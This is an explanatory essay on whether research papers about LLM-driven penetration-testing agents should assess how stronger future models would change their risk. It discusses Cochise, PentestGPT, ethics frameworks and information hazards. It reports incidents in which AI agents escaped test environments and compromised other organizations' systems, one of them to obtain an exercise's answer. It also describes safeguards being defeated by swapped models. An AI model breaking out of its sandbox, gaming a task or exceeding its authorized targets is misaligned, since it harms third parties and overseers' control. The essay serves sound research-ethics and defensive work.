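# Should Papers on AI Attack Tools Assess How Future Models Will Change Their Risk?

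## AI attack prototypes and how their risk can change after publication

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Specialists have long done most of this work by hand, with help from software tools. Since 2023, security researchers have published a growing number of systems in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) does much of the work. Given a goal, the model chooses a command, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next one. An attack prototype is a research system of this kind that attacks a test target.

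AI attack prototypes are dual-use, meaning they can help both defenders and attackers. A small firm that cannot afford a human tester might run one against its own network, while a criminal might run it against someone else's. The risk can change after publication because the language model is replaceable. Researchers test their prototype with the models available at the time, but next year's model may work in the same software. Some researchers therefore want papers to include a future-capability assessment, which explains how stronger models would change the prototype's benefits and harms.

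### Cochise, an ordinary example

Cochise is a penetration-testing agent from TU Wien in Vienna. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, present it as equipment for experiments, not as the strongest attacker they could build. It consists of a model, which the user rents from a company online or runs locally, and a harness (some papers say "scaffold"), the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools. The harness has 630 lines of code, between a third and a fifteenth of the size of the comparable systems that Happe and Cito counted.

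Happe and Cito tested the agent on the Game of Active Directory, a practice network with deliberate security flaws. It imitates a company's office network, with five virtual Windows servers, simulated users and three "domains", each an administrative unit with its own controlling server. The agent starts with control of one machine inside the network, as if a break-in had already happened, and tries to take over the rest. Happe and Cito ran the agent five times with each of two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It took over at least one domain in every run, and all three domains in three of the five runs with each model.

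That is a success rate of 60 percent for complete takeover, though with only five runs the figure could easily shift. It also applies to one combination of harness, models and network. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested an earlier version of Cochise on the same practice network with two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. Each of the six two-hour runs captured at least one user account, and the average was 1.8, whereas taking over a domain gives control of every account in it. The two versions differ in their harness as well as their models, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the newer models. Experiments that keep the harness fixed measure the models' contribution more cleanly.

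### What a conventional tool does differently

Testers have used automated tools for decades. Nessus scans systems for known weaknesses, and Metasploit delivers ready-made attack code. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe both as deterministic because they follow predefined rules and scripts and give mostly the same result when run twice on the same target. They can do only what their makers built into them.

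A scanner searching a shared folder can list a text file that contains login details, but it won't try the login elsewhere if no rule covers that. In a 2025 study, Cochise fetched a script from a shared folder on the practice network, and the model recognized the login details inside whenever it analyzed the script. It was far from reliable, though, as it failed to work out a second file, in which the password was encrypted, and missed the hint in a third.

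Maintainers of conventional tools constantly add new rules and attack code after release, but each addition takes someone's work and handles roughly what that person wrote it to handle. An agent gets most of its ability from a model that its developers neither made nor control. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students the methods of penetration testing, whereas writing conventional attack code is closer to making a key for one lock. Someone who writes an attack on a single flaw can disclose it to the vendor and hold the code back until a fix is out. Nobody can do that for an agent with a general instruction to find a way in, since there is no particular vendor to warn.

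### Changes that need nothing from the authors

The simplest change is for a user to swap the model. Happe and Cito designed Cochise to make this easy so that other researchers could compare models under equal conditions, and its code is public under a permissive license. Anyone who downloads the harness can connect it to a model that did not exist when Happe and Cito published. Happe and colleagues write that newer models raise the abilities of such tools "without any contribution or veto opportunity by the original author".

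Sometimes the provider upgrades the model behind an unchanged name, so nobody needs to swap anything. This can happen with closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. Google, for instance, lets software developers request either a specific "stable" model, which usually does not change, or the "latest" one, a label that Google moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud's *model versions* documentation describes a similar label that keeps an application on the newest stable model with no change to its code. A harness with such a label in its settings would get a new model without its owner doing anything. Choosing a specific version delays the change until Google retires that model, and then the user has to choose another one or stop.

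Happe and colleagues build a thought experiment on these two possibilities. A tool-maker adds the best available safeguards to keep the agent within the systems it has permission to attack. Later, a user swaps the model or the provider upgrades it, and the new model is capable enough to get around the safeguards. The tool can now do things its maker never intended, even though its code hasn't changed.

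Upgrading the model behind an attack prototype does not necessarily raise the prototype's risk. The provider of a closed model can monitor its use, refuse requests and ban accounts, and a new version may refuse attacks that the old one carried out. Providers have no such control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Until recently this mattered less for attack prototypes, because the models people could run privately were too weak to drive them. A prototype's risk therefore also depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

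In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best recent open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short exercises. The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, where AISI had fewer tests and trusts the comparison less. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer measurement by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, puts the open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups use different tests, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap has widened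 again.

If a lag of this size persists, a prototype that needs a closed model today could run on a private machine within a year, with no provider able to refuse. However, AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If open-weight models do catch up, the change is permanent, because developers cannot recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards.

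### What an ethics statement is for

Many security papers contain an ethics statement, in which the authors explain whom their work might help or hurt and why they went ahead. Much of the thinking behind these statements comes from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (roughly, doing good and limiting harm), justice, and respect for law and public interest. Several large security conferences now require a statement and can reject a paper over its ethics.

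Discussions of risk in papers on attack prototypes vary, but the checklist in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) gives a fair picture of their contents. Under the checklist, authors should identify the groups their work affects, weigh the benefits against the harms, and give their reasons for publishing. They should also describe concrete ways a malicious person could misuse the prototype. For each harm, they should either offer a mitigation, which is a concrete step that reduces the harm, or admit that the harm remains. Mitigations include withholding the code and telling defenders what to look for.

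The checklist covers harm during the experiment and harm from the prototype after its release, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the other. Cochise runs on a separate machine from the network it attacks, so the agent cannot tamper with its own code or records, and the target network can stay offline. This separation protects the laboratory, but it does not stop someone from downloading Cochise and attacking a real company with it.

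The real-world harm from a publication depends on its added risk, the risk it creates beyond what attackers could already do without it. In the ethics section of *Cochise*, Happe and Cito attribute the offensive capability to the models rather than to their small harness, and they expect attackers to keep using off-the-shelf tools. This judgment about added risk, like any other, is based on the models and tools that existed when they made it.

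### The proposal and three ways to read it

Happe and Cito wrote their checklist after auditing the ethics reporting of 54 papers on attack prototypes. Most of its items come from the conferences' rules. They added one new item, which they present as a requirement specific to language models: "the ethics statement should document how future model improvements could change their impact analysis."

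"Impact analysis" here means weighing benefits and harms, so predicting that the prototype will succeed more often is not enough by itself. "Could" suggests possibilities, not a firm forecast. The sentence sets no time span or standard of evidence and does not mention experiments. Under the audit's scoring rules, a paper got full marks on this point only if it considered how future models might increase harm, and half marks if it mentioned only the benefits. The rules are less clear about how much work this requires. They call the item future-capability "acknowledgment", but the question they attach to it is whether the paper analyzes the impact of future models, which sounds like more.

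The lightest form of assessment would be a sentence acknowledging that models are improving. In the ethics section of *Cochise*, for example, Happe and Cito write that they found the improvement in off-the-shelf models since their earlier work "especially concerning". That sentence does not explain which harms would grow with the next generation of models, or whether the case for releasing the code would still hold.

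A reasoned projection would start from something that limits the prototype now and work out what would follow if a better model removed that limit. In the 2025 results for Cochise, for example, about 36 percent of the agent's commands were invalid, and runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads that the agent had not followed up. If a later model made few such errors and pursued every lead, a small company would get a much better test for its money, and so would a criminal looking for a way in. The projection would also cover whether the mitigations would still work. Refusals by a provider help only while attackers need that provider's model, whereas advice on securing a network keeps some of its value whichever model is attacking. Reviewers could inspect and dispute each step of this reasoning, which requires no new experiment or numerical probability.

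The most demanding form of assessment would be to run the same prototype with several models and report the difference. Happe and colleagues already recommend testing at least two models, but they do so to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. Some papers come close to this kind of assessment in their ordinary evaluations. Gelei Deng and colleagues, in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), tested the second version of their agent PentestGPT on a standard set of hacking exercises. Counting the best of three attempts, it completed 91 percent of them with Claude Opus 4.5 and 85 percent with GPT-5.2. But those two models date from about the same time, so the six-point gap reveals little about how the agent would perform with a model two generations later.

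To isolate the effect of the model, researchers have to keep the harness fixed. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older PentestGPT, which needs a human operator and ran on Kimi K2.5, with a newer autonomous version on Claude Opus 4.8. Because both the harness and the model changed, the paper treats the comparison as a description of rising capability, not as evidence of its cause. The target also has to be hard enough for a better model to show its advantage. In the *Cochise* tests, both models took over the whole practice network in three runs out of five, so Happe and Cito concluded that networks of this difficulty leave little room for measuring further progress. Researchers can also test only models that already exist, so any claim about later models would still be a projection.

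## Arguments for assessing the effect of future models

### Harm over the whole life of the code

Happe and Cito briefly justify their new checklist item by saying that the potential harm of an attack prototype "grows automatically as foundation models improve". The full argument also relies on the fact that nobody can recall published code, because copies stay on other people's machines even if the original page disappears. People can therefore misuse the code for years, and better models to run in it will probably become available during that time. So anyone weighing the harm of publication should count it over the whole period, using the success rates of the models available in each year.

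Biologists have long worried that publication is irreversible. According to *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health*, access to a dual-use experiment is nearly impossible to control after publication, so discussions of the risks nearly always come too late. But someone who reads about a modified virus still needs a laboratory to make it. Happe and colleagues point out that attack agents have no comparable barrier, because anyone can start using an off-the-shelf model at very little cost.

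The period over which an author assesses risk can greatly change the estimate. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year with a published prototype. It succeeds in 5 percent of them in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third, because users connect it to newer models. That makes 85 successful attacks over three years. An author who assumed that the first year's rate would hold would expect 15.

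The example leaves out several factors. Attempts would probably rise with the success rate, because a tool that works attracts users, while defenders would fix some of the weaknesses it exploits. Attacks also differ in the damage they do. Miller and Selgelid, ethicists quoted in *Dual-use decision making*, measure the danger of dual-use research crudely by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. On that measure, a few break-ins at hospitals could outweigh dozens at small online shops.

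A bigger problem is that 85 is the total number of attacks that succeed with the prototype, whereas a decision to publish should depend on the added risk. Some of the criminals would have managed without the prototype. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "counterfactual possession". Attackers may discover the same thing themselves or get it from other attackers. Better models make this more likely, because they also help people with little training to write their own tools. Suppose that without the publication the same criminals would have had 65 successes with other tools, most of them in the third year:

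| Year | Prototype, with improving models | Prototype, if the first year's rate held | Other tools, if the authors had not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 65 |

The publication then adds 20 successful attacks. In general, the added harm is N × (p − q) × D summed over the years, where N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the success rate with the published prototype, q is the rate the attackers would have had without it, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. Better models raise both p and q, so a paper that forecasts only p will overstate the harm of publishing. The argument from harm over time is still sound, but it requires forecasting the difference between the two rates, which is harder.

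Shevlane and Dafoe would not let authors set q high on the grounds that some other group would soon publish a similar tool. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, because otherwise every group can excuse its own release by pointing to the others. They also reject the claim that a paper adds little to the existing literature. That seems too strict when a strong tool is already public, since attackers have it whatever the authors decide, but it is fair for tools that nobody has released yet.

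### Beneficence over time

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioral research, and sets out four principles. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily and know the risks. Justice means spreading the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Respect for law and public interest means checking the law, being open about methods and being accountable for one's actions. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing probable benefits, minimizing probable harms, and assessing both systematically.

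Under beneficence, researchers should also consider how malicious people might use their published results, and whether the harm might outweigh the benefits. With an attack prototype, most of this harm would come after publication, possibly with models that did not exist at the time of writing, so the assessment should cover later models too. Happe and Cito label this item "Beneficence (over time)".

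The original guidelines do not mention replaceable models, but two passages contain similar reasoning about time. For newly found software flaws, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues call the calculation of benefits "a function of time", because criminals may exploit a flaw faster than others can fix it. They also want researchers to protect records that identify people for as long as the researchers control those records. Authors lose control of a prototype as soon as they publish it. If they have a similar duty to the people the prototype might harm, they can fulfill most of that duty only before release.

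The same guidelines also limit what authors have to consider. Under them, researchers should identify harms from "objective, generally accepted facts or studies". A measured trend across several generations of models fits that description much better than a guess about what a future model will do. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues also warn that trying to avert all risk can discourage useful research.

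Under *The Menlo Report*, researchers themselves must point out plausible risks and explain how they will manage them, without leaving this to outside reviewers. A skeptic could object that US federal rules on research with human subjects tell ethics boards not to consider possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, but that rule limits only the boards. Happe and Cito note that a prototype that attacks only an isolated laboratory network, with no human participants, typically doesn't trigger an ethics review. If its authors don't discuss later misuse, there may be no ethics board to raise it.

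### What authors could have foreseen

People are commonly held responsible for harm they could reasonably have anticipated and done something about. If authors can anticipate that stronger models will make their prototype more dangerous, and can still act on that knowledge, they should consider that added risk before publishing.

In 2005, the InterAcademy Panel, a group of national science academies, adopted a similar standard for biology. Its statement on biosecurity said that scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work, and that good intentions do not justify ignoring possible misuse. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement.

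Happe and colleagues explore the limits of this standard in a thought experiment in which a replacement model defeats safeguards that were adequate at release. They assume that the tool-maker, given the knowledge and technology of the time, could not reasonably have anticipated the new model's ability or how it gets around the safeguards. They argue that there is then less basis for blame, because blame normally requires that a person could foresee the harm and had enough power to prevent it. Blaming the tool-maker afterwards would backdate accountability to a time when those conditions did not hold. The tool-maker still helped to cause the harm, and may keep some responsibilities that come with the role.

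This reasoning is convincing as long as the assumption is true, but the assumption has become harder to make, because an author publishing in late 2026 knows of improvements that someone publishing a prototype in 2023 had little evidence to predict. GPT-3.5, which many early prototypes used, showed limited hacking ability, and GPT-4 only hinted at more. Happe and colleagues describe two later waves of improvement. Models trained to reason step by step, which arrived around the start of 2025, brought some prototypes level with junior human testers. A stronger generation followed from about November 2025, and the reported results for Cochise improved 16- to 25-fold, though its harness had also changed.

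Authors have good reason to expect that future models will escape some restrictions, even though nobody can say today how a model released in 2028 will escape a particular one. Happe and colleagues cite incidents from tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models in which agents broke out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. The OpenAI agent did this to get the answer to a hacking exercise it was supposed to solve. It would be unfair to blame authors for missing the exact mechanism, but with every new generation of models it becomes easier to blame them for not considering that a restriction might fail. The size of the next improvement is harder to predict, as AISI's warning about the unusually large jumps of April 2026 illustrates.

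If authors were responsible only for the harms they foresaw, they would have a reason not to look for any. *The Menlo Report* avoids this by comparing authors with a reasonable researcher, who has the knowledge and exercises the care that the community expects. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues expect the community's view of what is reasonable to change as researchers gain experience. Authors may therefore now need to make forecasts that would have seemed eccentric in 2023.

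Authors can't control which models users connect to a tool after its release, but they have some power to prevent harm beforehand, because they decide whether to publish the code, in what form and with what advice to defenders. An assessment can influence those choices, which is a good reason to include it in the paper instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle for judging acts that have both good and bad results, a person may accept a harm that they foresee but do not intend. Foreseeing a harm therefore doesn't make publication wrong. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky biological experiments, lists the doctrine's conditions, one of which is that the intended good must outweigh the foreseen harm. An author who uses the doctrine to justify publishing an attack prototype has to compare the good with the harm, and both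 change as models improve.

### Responsibility spread among many people

Foreseeability is harder to apply when many people contribute to an outcome and none of them does anything obviously wrong. For example, a researcher might publish a harness, a company might upgrade its model, and an administrator might start an authorized test in which the agent strays into another firm's network. All three may have acted reasonably.

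*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) argues that in such cases everyone who helped to cause the harm should, by default, bear full moral responsibility for it, whatever they intended. The default can be overridden, for example if someone shows that they were not involved. Floridi took the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule that can make the keeper of an animal or the maker of a defective product liable without proof of fault. The main purpose is to prevent harm, because people who know in advance that they will have to answer for the result have a reason to be careful and to put pressure on each other.

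Two Dutch court cases show how the default can lead to different results. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side. In a 1948 case where a third cyclist had joined them, the Supreme Court held all three fully responsible, because each could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had tied up alongside three others on a river where only three could moor side by side. The same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

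Researchers who build attack prototypes are in the cyclists' position before publication, when they can still change or withhold the code. Afterwards they are more like the owners of the first three boats, and a user who connects a stronger model, or a company that upgrades one, is better placed to prevent harm. Read this way, Floridi's theory supports an assessment at the time of release, when researchers can do the most. It gives much weaker support to blaming them years later for something they could no longer change.

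The theory also fits accidents better than crimes. Floridi developed it for harms that arise from morally neutral acts, and a criminal break-in is wrong in itself. Happe and colleagues accept that the user ordinarily bears the primary responsibility, but they think the theory could extend full responsibility to researchers who build offensive agents. Floridi concedes that assigning full responsibility by default can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, and that it may make them too cautious and discourage innovation. He proposes telling people about the rule in advance and designing incentives for taking reasonable risks. Asking authors for an assessment is much milder, since it alerts them to the problem and gives them a limited task without making them liable for every later attack.

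Spreading responsibility does not require adopting Floridi's default. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) recommends looking at who is responsible at each stage of the research, instead of focusing on researchers' intentions at the time of the ethics review. It also warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as an accusation, which discourages discussion. This is a reason to make the assessment a routine part of a paper rather than demand it only from authors whom reviewers distrust.

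Some scientists would refuse any responsibility for assessing misuse, but that position gives no reason to assess this year's models and leave out next year's. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, uses the name "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists can make decisions about research without morally appraising how others are likely to use the knowledge. If that is right, researchers who publish attack prototypes don't have to assess misuse with either present or future models. But an author who discusses misuse in an ethics statement has already begun such an appraisal.

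### Collingridge's dilemma

Authors might accept some responsibility and still prefer to wait until the effects of stronger models are clearer. David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, explained in 1980 why waiting is risky. Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as adding that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

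According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology becomes hard to control because people and institutions adjust to it and acquire an interest in keeping it. A published attack prototype can get out of control without any such support, since a few copies are enough. A regulator can still restrict an established product, though with difficulty, whereas a prototype's authors can correct their paper but not other people's copies of the code.

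The Collingridge dilemma does not show that early forecasts are reliable. If anything, it supports the objection that they are guesswork. Collingridge's own remedies are mostly ways to keep decisions correctable, such as keeping several options open and avoiding technologies that tolerate errors badly. But Genus and Stirling note that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar past decisions, even when people know little about the new technology. Authors cannot test their prototype with a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can look at what happened to earlier prototypes when stronger models arrived. In the field of responsible innovation, anticipation means exploring possibilities rather than making predictions, which fits the wording of Happe and Cito's checklist item.

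Releasing something in stages makes the decision easier to correct. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and then released the model in steps. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious person could do the same. Holding something back can therefore delay misuse, but for how long depends on how easily others can rebuild it, and a small harness is probably easier to rebuild than GPT-2 was. Happe and colleagues want conferences to require a dual-use assessment that covers, among other things, whether authors can reverse a release. A forecast about future models would help authors decide how much reversibility matters for their prototype.

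### The same forecast for defenders and attackers

In Happe and Cito's audit, seven of the 54 papers mention that future models will make their attack prototypes more effective, but only as a benefit. A more effective prototype would find and exploit weaknesses more often, which would also help criminals. Evidence good enough to support the claim about defenders is therefore good enough to support one about attackers, and if it is too weak, the paper should make neither claim.

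Forecasting only the benefits also distorts the comparison of benefits and harms. Suppose, with the same invented success rates, that small companies use the prototype for 100 tests a year on their own networks. An author who applies the rising rates to the companies and the constant 5 percent to the criminals will count 85 successful tests and 15 successful attacks. Applying the rising rates to both groups gives 85 of each. A successful test may do more or less good than a successful attack does harm, but the gap between 85 and 15 comes only from using different rates for the two groups.

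There can be good reasons to expect future models to help defenders more than attackers. A provider may serve only verified testers, and a company that finds a weakness in its own network can fix it. Authors who expect defenders to gain more for reasons like these can say so, which would itself be an assessment of how future models will change the risk. Readers could then judge whether the reasons would still hold with an open-weight model.

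The consistency argument is limited on its own. Authors can be consistent by deleting the sentence about benefits, and the argument doesn't apply to papers that never mention future models. But some of those papers depend on an unstated forecast. Happe and colleagues report that authors often say their prototypes are not effective enough for real-world misuse. When the authors also release their code, that claim is reassuring only if the prototype stays ineffective for as long as people can use it.

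### Forecasts as a reason to publish

An honest forecast can strengthen the case for publication, though some authors may fear that it will always count against them. If a prototype is weak today but its authors have reason to expect it to be strong in two years, publishing now gives defenders two years to prepare.

In the invented example, publication added 20 successful attacks over three years, and 80 of the prototype's 85 successes came in the second and third years. If the early warning led defenders to fix enough weaknesses to stop 20 of those 80, publication would do no net harm. If they stopped more, it would reduce harm overall. An author who assumed that the prototype would stay at 5 percent would have nothing to warn about and would miss this benefit.

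According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a warning helps defenders only if they don't already know about the problem, someone can find a solution, and the solution reaches the people who need it. These conditions often hold for ordinary software flaws, because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. They held much less well in 2003, when a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key.

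Happe and Cito found that attack prototypes mostly automate known attacks, so countermeasures usually exist, but each organization has to apply them to its own network. By late 2026, defenders learn little from a general warning that AI can attack company networks. A more specific forecast could still be useful. For example, an encrypted password stopped Cochise in 2025. If researchers expect later models to succeed, they can advise administrators to remove files containing such passwords from shared folders before attackers have an agent that can use them.

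Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing the possible forms of publication, from basic findings to code to easy-to-use tools. The findings provide most of an early warning, while unskilled attackers benefit mainly from working code. The same forecast could lead authors to publish their results immediately and give the code only to other researchers. This is only a partial solution, because Shevlane and Dafoe expect that a paper without code will often prompt further work that makes the attack easier to carry out.

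## Objections that such assessments are guesswork or help attackers

### Authors as forecasters

Researchers who build an attack prototype can show what it did on a test network. They have no special knowledge of what AI companies will release in two years, and their reviewers can't check a prediction about it. A skeptic could fairly ask why a paper judged on its experiments should include a section that nobody can test.

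Philosophers had a similar dispute over nanotechnology in the 2000s. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists for debating what the technology might one day do to human beings. They would start with a development that was theoretically possible at best (the "if"), then treat the ethical problem it would raise (the "then") as needing immediate attention, forgetting that the development was hypothetical. For example, withholding a treatment that made people immortal might be a kind of killing, but Nordmann objected when enthusiasts used this to accuse anyone who doubted that the research would succeed.

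One of Nordmann's examples looks much like a forecast about attack prototypes. In 2002, paralyzed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words on a computer at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they managed 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. According to the notes of a workshop on the subject, similar progress might bring them near the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that no existing trend led there, because steering a device by concentrating is different from communicating a thought.

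A security author could see an agent's success rate on a practice network rise from 20 to 60 percent, extrapolate, and wrongly conclude that the next model will break into banks. The practice network has deliberate flaws, so an agent could score 100 percent there and still fail against a bank whose staff are watching for attacks.

Nordmann also considers ethical concern a scarce resource, which people waste on incredible futures. Because page limits and reviewers' patience are finite, an ethics section about the models of 2029 could crowd out advice on the current prototype. The audit by Happe and Cito suggests that such advice is already rare.

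However, Nordmann accepts that some extrapolations are reasonable, and thinks people can recognize them by examining present conditions instead of the imagined outcome. He contrasts the nanotechnology debates with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody had to assume a scientific breakthrough.

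Some claims about better models meet this standard. For example, a paper might state that "if a model issues half as many invalid commands, our agent will probably get further through the same network". That claim mainly requires knowledge of the prototype, which its builders know better than anyone. They don't have to say when the better model will arrive, and anyone can test the claim when it does. A prediction that "by 2028, criminals will use agents like ours to rob banks" would instead require knowledge of AI companies, criminals and banks.

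The conditional claim still needs evidence. Cochise might not succeed much more often with a model that issued no invalid commands, because the agent could get stuck at the next obstacle. Authors also have to show that the model, not their harness, causes the errors, which is a good reason to run the prototype with more than one model.

Grunwald, who took part in the same nanotechnology debate, argued that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies as long as readers can tell how well supported it is, though he would not call the result applied ethics. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a practical way to show this by separating whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, how well it does it compared with other methods, and whether anyone uses it that way. Researchers who build a typical prototype have evidence about its performance in a laboratory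 but none about real use, and they can say so.

Goldstein and Sastry also borrow the idea of a safety margin from engineering. If a system falls just short of a dangerous task, and known techniques for improving a finished model could close the gap, evaluators may treat the system as plausibly able to do the task. Authors could base a similar margin on how much their prototype improved with earlier model changes.

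Recent experience suggests that assuming no change is riskier than making a cautious projection. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, both novices and technically skilled people struggled with the harder hacking exercises when given eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no expertise in the field can now solve all of these exercises with an AI coding agent. The software around the models also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better models. But an author who took lasting reassurance from the 2025 result would have been forecasting no change, and that forecast would have been wrong.

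The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face is weaker evidence against the guesswork objection. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), expert assessments and benchmarks had already given reason to expect that models could do this. But Epoch AI published that judgment the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, when it was easier to see which evidence had mattered.

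### Stronger tools and the number of attacks

Measuring a rise in a prototype's success rate, even accurately, does not measure a rise in crime. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe disputes the idea that better AI tools automatically mean more attacks. He led AI security work at Meta before co-founding a security company, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, and he wrote the essay in response to predictions about Claude Mythos. He argues that if the idea were right, free chatbots that pass for human would already have led to a huge increase in scam messages, AI voices to a surge in phone fraud, and deepfakes to widespread misinformation. He sees some of each, but far less than the alarmed predictions suggested.

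Saxe's explanation is that attackers take the easiest route to results. Most succeed with fake emails, stolen passwords and known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. A tool that finds new flaws does little for them, because a shortage of flaws never held them back.

In a comment under the essay, a reader disputed Saxe's account of the history, citing official US figures in which losses to internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. These totals neither confirm nor refute the account, because they don't separate AI-assisted fraud from the rest and they start two years before ChatGPT.

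Saxe's argument is also weaker against attack prototypes than against tools that find new flaws. Prototypes mostly automate known techniques, the kind that Saxe says criminals already rely on. Criminals using these techniques may be limited by skilled people's time, which a better agent would save. *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, a forum post, predicts that attackers will turn to targets that are "secure-by-apathy", meaning that nobody has bothered to attack them. If so, in the formula for added harm, N × (p − q) × D, the number of attempts N would rise along with the success rate p, though Saxe's examples show that N doesn't have to rise when p does.

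Experts also disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects it to favor defense, because AI is good at detection and bad at deception. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) contains the contrary argument that the most powerful AI needs so much computing power that defenders may not be able to afford it for everything they have to protect, while attackers can concentrate on one part. It would be unreasonable to expect a paper on a single prototype to resolve this dispute.

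Research on AI and biological weapons shows how easily researchers can move from a claim about capability to a claim about harm. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the available studies and judged them often speculative. In an early study, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers suggested that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had not compared the students with people who had only the internet. A later study randomly assigned 45 participants to use the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and the plans made with the model did not score significantly higher.

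These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are a poor guide to today's models, but the criticism of the method still applies. Planning is also only an early step, since the attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent. Likewise, a criminal who breaks into a company's network still has to make money from it, which a test on a practice network doesn't measure.

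Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study the whole chain of steps and use proper comparisons, not to stop looking ahead. Saxe also asks for better questions, such as which goals attackers could newly reach, which groups would gain, and what would slow their adoption of a new tool. Researchers who build a prototype can often say something about goals and groups, but they should not estimate the total number of attacks unless they have evidence about attackers' behavior.

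### What a forecast tells attackers

Even a well-founded assessment can be a problem, because attackers can read it too. If an author writes that the agent usually fails at one step and that a better model would get past it, an attacker learns to keep the tool and either try to fix that step or wait for a better model.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can create this risk, but so can a general idea without any details, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs.

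An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public. Attackers have to search through many ways to do harm, so anyone who picks out the most promising one saves them work. An assessment could therefore be harmful even if every fact in it already appeared in the paper's results.

How much attackers gain depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. These people gain the most, because a highly skilled attacker can run a published prototype and see where it fails, and a beginner can't do much with a technical diagnosis.

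Whether describing a prototype's limit helps attackers also depends on what causes the limit. If only a better model can remove it, attackers can do little except wait, and they will get the improvement anyway once they connect the new model. But if a programmer could remove it by changing the harness, attackers could learn from the description what to change.

A weakness may disappear quickly even without such help. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, critics objected that the model would be useless for automated disinformation because its text was hard to direct. Other researchers soon built models that people could steer with information such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe don't suggest that the criticism prompted this work. They conclude that authors should assess a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow it, not by the faults of a single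 model.

Authors can reduce the hazard by describing how the risk is likely to change and leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. They can test each sentence by asking who could act on it. If a paper warns that "later models will probably be able to use passwords left in shared folders," administrators can remove those passwords today. An explanation that "the agent fails because our software handles this type of file badly" doesn't help administrators, but a programmer could use it to fix the tool immediately. Authors could share that kind of detail privately with the company whose model they used or with a government body that tests models.

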